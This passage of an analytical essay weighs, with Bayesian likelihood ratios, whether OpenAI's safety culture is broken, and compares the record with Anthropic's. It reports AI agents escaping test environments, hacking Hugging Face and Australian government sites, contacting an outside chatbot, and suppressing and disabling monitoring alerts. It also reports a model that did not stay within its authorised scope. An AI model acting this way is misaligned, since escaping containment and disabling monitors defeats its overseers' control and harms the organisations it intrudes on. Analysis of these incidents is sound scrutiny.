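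According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The public learned of it only after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the affected organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

The delay was concealment only if someone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion earlier. If the company discovered it during its review, its monitoring was at fault, and the late disclosure has the same cause as the Hugging Face attack. If a manager knew in June and kept quiet, that was a separate decision and should get its own likelihood ratio. Until a court or the Australian government establishes who knew what and when, it is safer to count the intrusion and the delay together with the other escapes.

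### Three dismissals in October 2026

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute over the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

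OpenAI says the three people it dismissed mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies more than once. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The leaders gave no details.

The three give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he calls the dismissals pretextual, meaning the stated reasons hide the real one. Wang says OpenAI blamed her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported her mistake at once.

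Wiblin finds it suspicious that the company gave three different reasons in three simultaneous meetings. But he adds that *The Wall Street Journal* has since reported that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation, and a company that suspected three people of leaking would probably also dismiss them at the same time. OpenAI's refusal to give details is about equally likely in either case, because employers' lawyers usually advise silence.

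The three deny leaking the concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model that appeared in the press on 1 September. If one of them did leak them, the dismissal would have punished a breach of confidentiality but also a person who warned the public about a risk. Even a full account of the facts might therefore not settle what the dismissal reveals about the company's norms.

Their joint letter contains evidence that favours OpenAI. The three describe an open culture that the company "has prized in the past" and say they are writing to defend it. They also say board members and executives had supported Balesni's work on monitoring. If the people with the most reason to resent OpenAI say staff could speak freely until that week, a long-standing norm of punishing objectors becomes less likely. Wang's own statement is evidence against this, since she says they were not the first people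 OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors, with a narrower task than METR had proposed.

### Robinson's argument

Robinson's essay, as quoted in Mint, contains an argument with four steps:

1. The people who run OpenAI succeeded through extreme confidence.
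2. Their approach to safety therefore starts from the belief that they can solve problems as they arise.
3. The company sprints from one launch to the next, and incidents such as this summer's follow.
4. People who work like this should not be building systems that could become smarter than we are.

The first step is probably true, but it is also true of nearly every successful young company, including those with sound norms. It is a reason to look for overconfidence at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that there is any.

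Robinson's testimony matters most for the second step, because he could see whether people treated an unsolved problem as a reason to wait. But he speaks in general terms and doesn't say how many launches went ahead with unfinished tests, so an outsider can't easily check his account.

In the third step Robinson relies on the same intrusions as Bonta, so a critic shouldn't count them twice. He adds what he saw on ordinary days, but even there he isn't wholly independent of earlier witnesses, because he presents himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues".

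The fourth step changes the question to whether OpenAI's culture is adequate for the technology it is building. A culture can be too careless for a very dangerous technology without regularly producing misconduct, just as a competent bus company might be unfit to run an airline. He wants AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields, and new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. Both proposals fit this reading because they would help people who mean well but don't know enough. So even if every step is sound, his argument mainly supports the claim that OpenAI's culture is inadequate for its task. This is weaker than the claim that the culture is broken in the sense used here, but arguably more important.

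OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson is describing a tendency, not a norm without exceptions, so a single pause would not refute the claim. Only the proportion of cases in which the company waited would count against it.

### California's argument

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings, that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first. The state makes these allegations on information and belief, meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them.

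No court had ruled on the case by the end of November. The latest coverage, such as Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, does not mention OpenAI filing an answer. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer after receiving a summons, so the lack of one is not yet informative.

The state argues that the escape was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed their usual protections and tested them in a flawed environment. Removing the protections isn't damning in itself, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could certainly foresee that an agent might try to escape, but this escape was harder to foresee because it used a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

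A careful laboratory would assume that its containment has unknown flaws and would monitor what gets through. The complaint is much stronger on this point. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. But poor monitoring may be common in the industry. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

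**Did OpenAI ignore warnings?** The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. Staff who see a warning and carry on may share a bad norm, while staff who never see it may have poor tools or too much to read. A week after filing, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", which leaves out the possibility that staff missed them. The allegation that would tell us most about culture, if proven, is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove it, the state would have to show who had that evidence and who decided to continue.

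The 80 losses of control can't show that OpenAI is careless without the number of tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit, or about a third. The rest may have been trivial, or private matters between OpenAI and the organisations affected. If they were as serious as the 27, OpenAI was choosing what to tell the public.

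The most informative of these incidents happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In July, OpenAI had taken days to notice anything, so its monitoring had improved a great deal, though its ability to stop a run still lagged behind. The better monitoring suggests that OpenAI took the July attack seriously.

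Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The company reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites the report against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press. The fault is real and the state is entitled to use it, but a voluntary admission is weaker evidence of a broken culture than its content suggests. If regulators treat every such admission as proof of a broken culture, other laboratories will publish less.

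Even if the state proves all the conduct it alleges, the cause could be a rushed schedule set by two executives, a monitoring team that was too small, or the habits of the whole industry, rather than a broken culture at OpenAI. The state may never have to choose between these explanations, because it is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires proof of a shared norm. OpenAI could therefore lose the case without any court deciding whether its culture is broken.

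Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says that the office had served a subpoena at the end of September and received little beyond blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. Companies that expect a lawsuit often hand over as little as they can, whatever their safety culture, so this is close to no evidence about OpenAI's.

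OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out is only partly fair. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. So far he has sued only OpenAI. That may be because the two companies behaved differently, or only because the Hugging Face attack was easier to build a case on.

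### Pauses, a shelved release and outside investigators

OpenAI has also done things that a reckless company would be less likely to do. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. After the September escape it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and both groups' findings appeared on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own report. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

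All of this came after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and public exposure gives even a careless company a reason to act carefully. Suppose that, once the public knows, 90% of careful laboratories and 60% of careless ones would pause training. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67, and a pause lowers a 20% belief that the culture is broken to 14%. If nobody outside knew, and 50% of careful laboratories but only 5% of careless ones would pause, the ratio would be 0.1 and the belief would fall to 2%. So the August pause is some evidence against a broken culture, but much weaker evidence than the same pause in June would have been.

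The shelved release deserves more credit than the August pause. The public was already watching OpenAI closely, but nobody outside the company knew how this model had behaved in its tests, and withholding it cost the company sales. The outside investigation deserves less credit than the shelved release but more than the pause. OpenAI could hardly have avoided some kind of investigation after the attack, but it could have hired a friendlier firm. The METR and Redwood report revealed the scale of the attack, which would be surprising if OpenAI had picked investigators to protect it. However, METR and Redwood called their own work brief.

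Other steps earn almost no credit because OpenAI had to take them. For example, in September it added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit foundation. A 2025 agreement with California required it to appoint such a director within a year, and *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the deadline was only about six weeks away.

### Where two readers end up

The table combines the whole record, grouped by root, for two imaginary readers. Where the facts are in dispute, the trusting reader accepts OpenAI's account and the sceptical reader accepts its critics'. Both start out believing there is a 20% chance that the culture is broken.

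The likelihood ratios are judgements, not measurements. Each compares how likely the evidence would be at a laboratory with a broken culture and at one with sound norms and no unusual pressure.

| Evidence, grouped by root | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the top executives in 2023 and 2024: the board's accusation and the exit agreements | 1.2 | 3 |
| Time and resources for safety work: the computing pledge, the GPT-4o testing and the dissolved teams | 1.1 | 2 |
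| Control of agents in 2026: Hugging Face, Australia, the other escapes and late disclosures | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| The three dismissals | 1 | 2.5 |
| What insiders add about norms: Leike and Robinson | 1.2 | 2 |
| Pauses, the shelved release and outside investigators | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All of them multiplied | 0.87 | 67.5 |
| Belief that the culture is broken | 18% | 94% |

The trusting reader ends up trusting OpenAI slightly less than he did at the start. He thinks that a lawyer went too far in the exit agreements, that agents escape from careful laboratories too, and that OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three employees. The sceptical reader is almost certain that the culture is broken. She thinks the company silenced people who could have warned the public and kept testing when it knew its safeguards were weak.

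Her 94% is too high even on her own reading of the facts. The exit agreements and the dismissals suggest a norm of silence, while the intrusions and the testing suggest a norm of haste. She can multiply all the ratios together only if one broken culture would make both kinds of incident more likely. If the two norms are unrelated, she has to judge them separately. Starting from a 20% prior for each, the evidence about silence and candour (ratios of 3 and 2.5) raises the probability of a norm of silence to 65%, and the remaining evidence raises the probability of a norm of haste to 69%.

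The result does not depend on any single group of incidents. If the sceptical reader adopted the trusting reader's figure for any one row, she would still be at 87% or more. If the trusting reader adopted one of hers, he would reach 35% at most. If she started at 10% instead of 20%, she would end at 88%.

The result depends most on the reader's judgement of what a laboratory with sound norms would have done in OpenAI's position, with the same rivals, investors and fame. If the sceptical reader grants that the pressure would have led a quarter of such laboratories to leave the same record as a broken one, her combined ratio falls from 67.5 to 3.8, and her belief from 94% to 49%. If she grants that half would have done so, her belief falls to 33%. The trusting reader's figure hardly changes, because he has already allowed for this pressure in every row.

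So the two readers could agree on every date and document and still disagree about how far the pressure on OpenAI excuses its conduct. More incidents of the same kind won't settle that. It would help to see how OpenAI behaves if the whole industry slows down, or to look at another laboratory in the same race.

### The same exercise for Anthropic

Anthropic is the closest comparison, because former OpenAI employees founded it over concerns about safety and it sells similar products to similar customers. It also has its own list of incidents.

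In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public document that sets safety conditions for its models. It had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This broke a promise about safety, which the company is known for, and its leaders made the decision, so it can't be blamed on junior employees. A defender could reply that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and that Anthropic changed the text openly instead of quietly ignoring it. But a pledge that a company drops once keeping it would hurt the company was never strong evidence of good norms.

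The list also includes the three test intrusions that Anthropic found in its own records in July, three months after the first of them.

*Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could have sought the block, and it would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also have required safety tests, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

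Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to Wiblin, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but blamed communication. On 30 November Amodei published a new outline. This time he wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*).

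Companies with sound norms lobby for laws that suit them, and they usually circulate drafts in private. Wiblin calls the proposal wrong-headed but accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide powers to a federal government whose officials were hostile to it. The bill is therefore weak evidence of a broken culture. It is better evidence that Anthropic's public reputation and private interests can diverge, and the change of course came only after the leak.

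Anthropic's standard severance agreements also once included promises not to criticise the company, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024. He said that Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity.

Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei denies that a safety incident caused the delay. If that is right, the delay resembles the pause that earned so much credit earlier, which no exposure had prompted. But Anthropic announced the delay itself, soon after preparing to sell shares to the public and while Amodei was campaigning for a law on the subject. Outsiders also can't check when the training would otherwise have started. The law he wants would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, whereas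 Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own.

| Evidence about Anthropic | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| The dropped pledge to pause | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| The test intrusions | 1.1 | 2 |
| The draft bill | 1 | 1.5 |
| The severance terms | 1 | 1.2 |
| Warnings from staff who left | 1 | 1.3 |
| The delayed training, the search of its own records and the evaluators it has admitted | 0.5 | 0.9 |
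| All of them multiplied | 0.61 | 10.5 |
| Belief that the culture is broken, from 20% | 13% | 72% |

The sceptical reader uses a slightly lower ratio for Anthropic's intrusions than for OpenAI's because Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open and the company found the cases itself. The ratio for staff warnings is lower because the best-known person to leave, a researcher who resigned after the Hugging Face attack, was mainly protesting where the technology is heading.

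A sceptical reader who treats both companies alike should therefore be worried about both. Her combined ratio for OpenAI is more than six times Anthropic's, and nearly all the gap comes from the conduct of OpenAI's top executives in 2023 and 2024 and the three dismissals. Without those two rows and Anthropic's severance terms, the totals are almost equal, at 9.0 and 8.8. If she also grants that pressure would lead a quarter of sound laboratories to leave the same record, her estimates are 49% for OpenAI and 44% for Anthropic.

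Even the remaining gap between the two companies' records may partly reflect closer scrutiny of OpenAI. The trial between Elon Musk and Altman put evidence about OpenAI's executives on the public record, including Altman's stakes of more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI is also older and has far more users who could complain. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. If it ever publishes what it receives, critics will be able to compare internal files that the same investigators requested at the same time.
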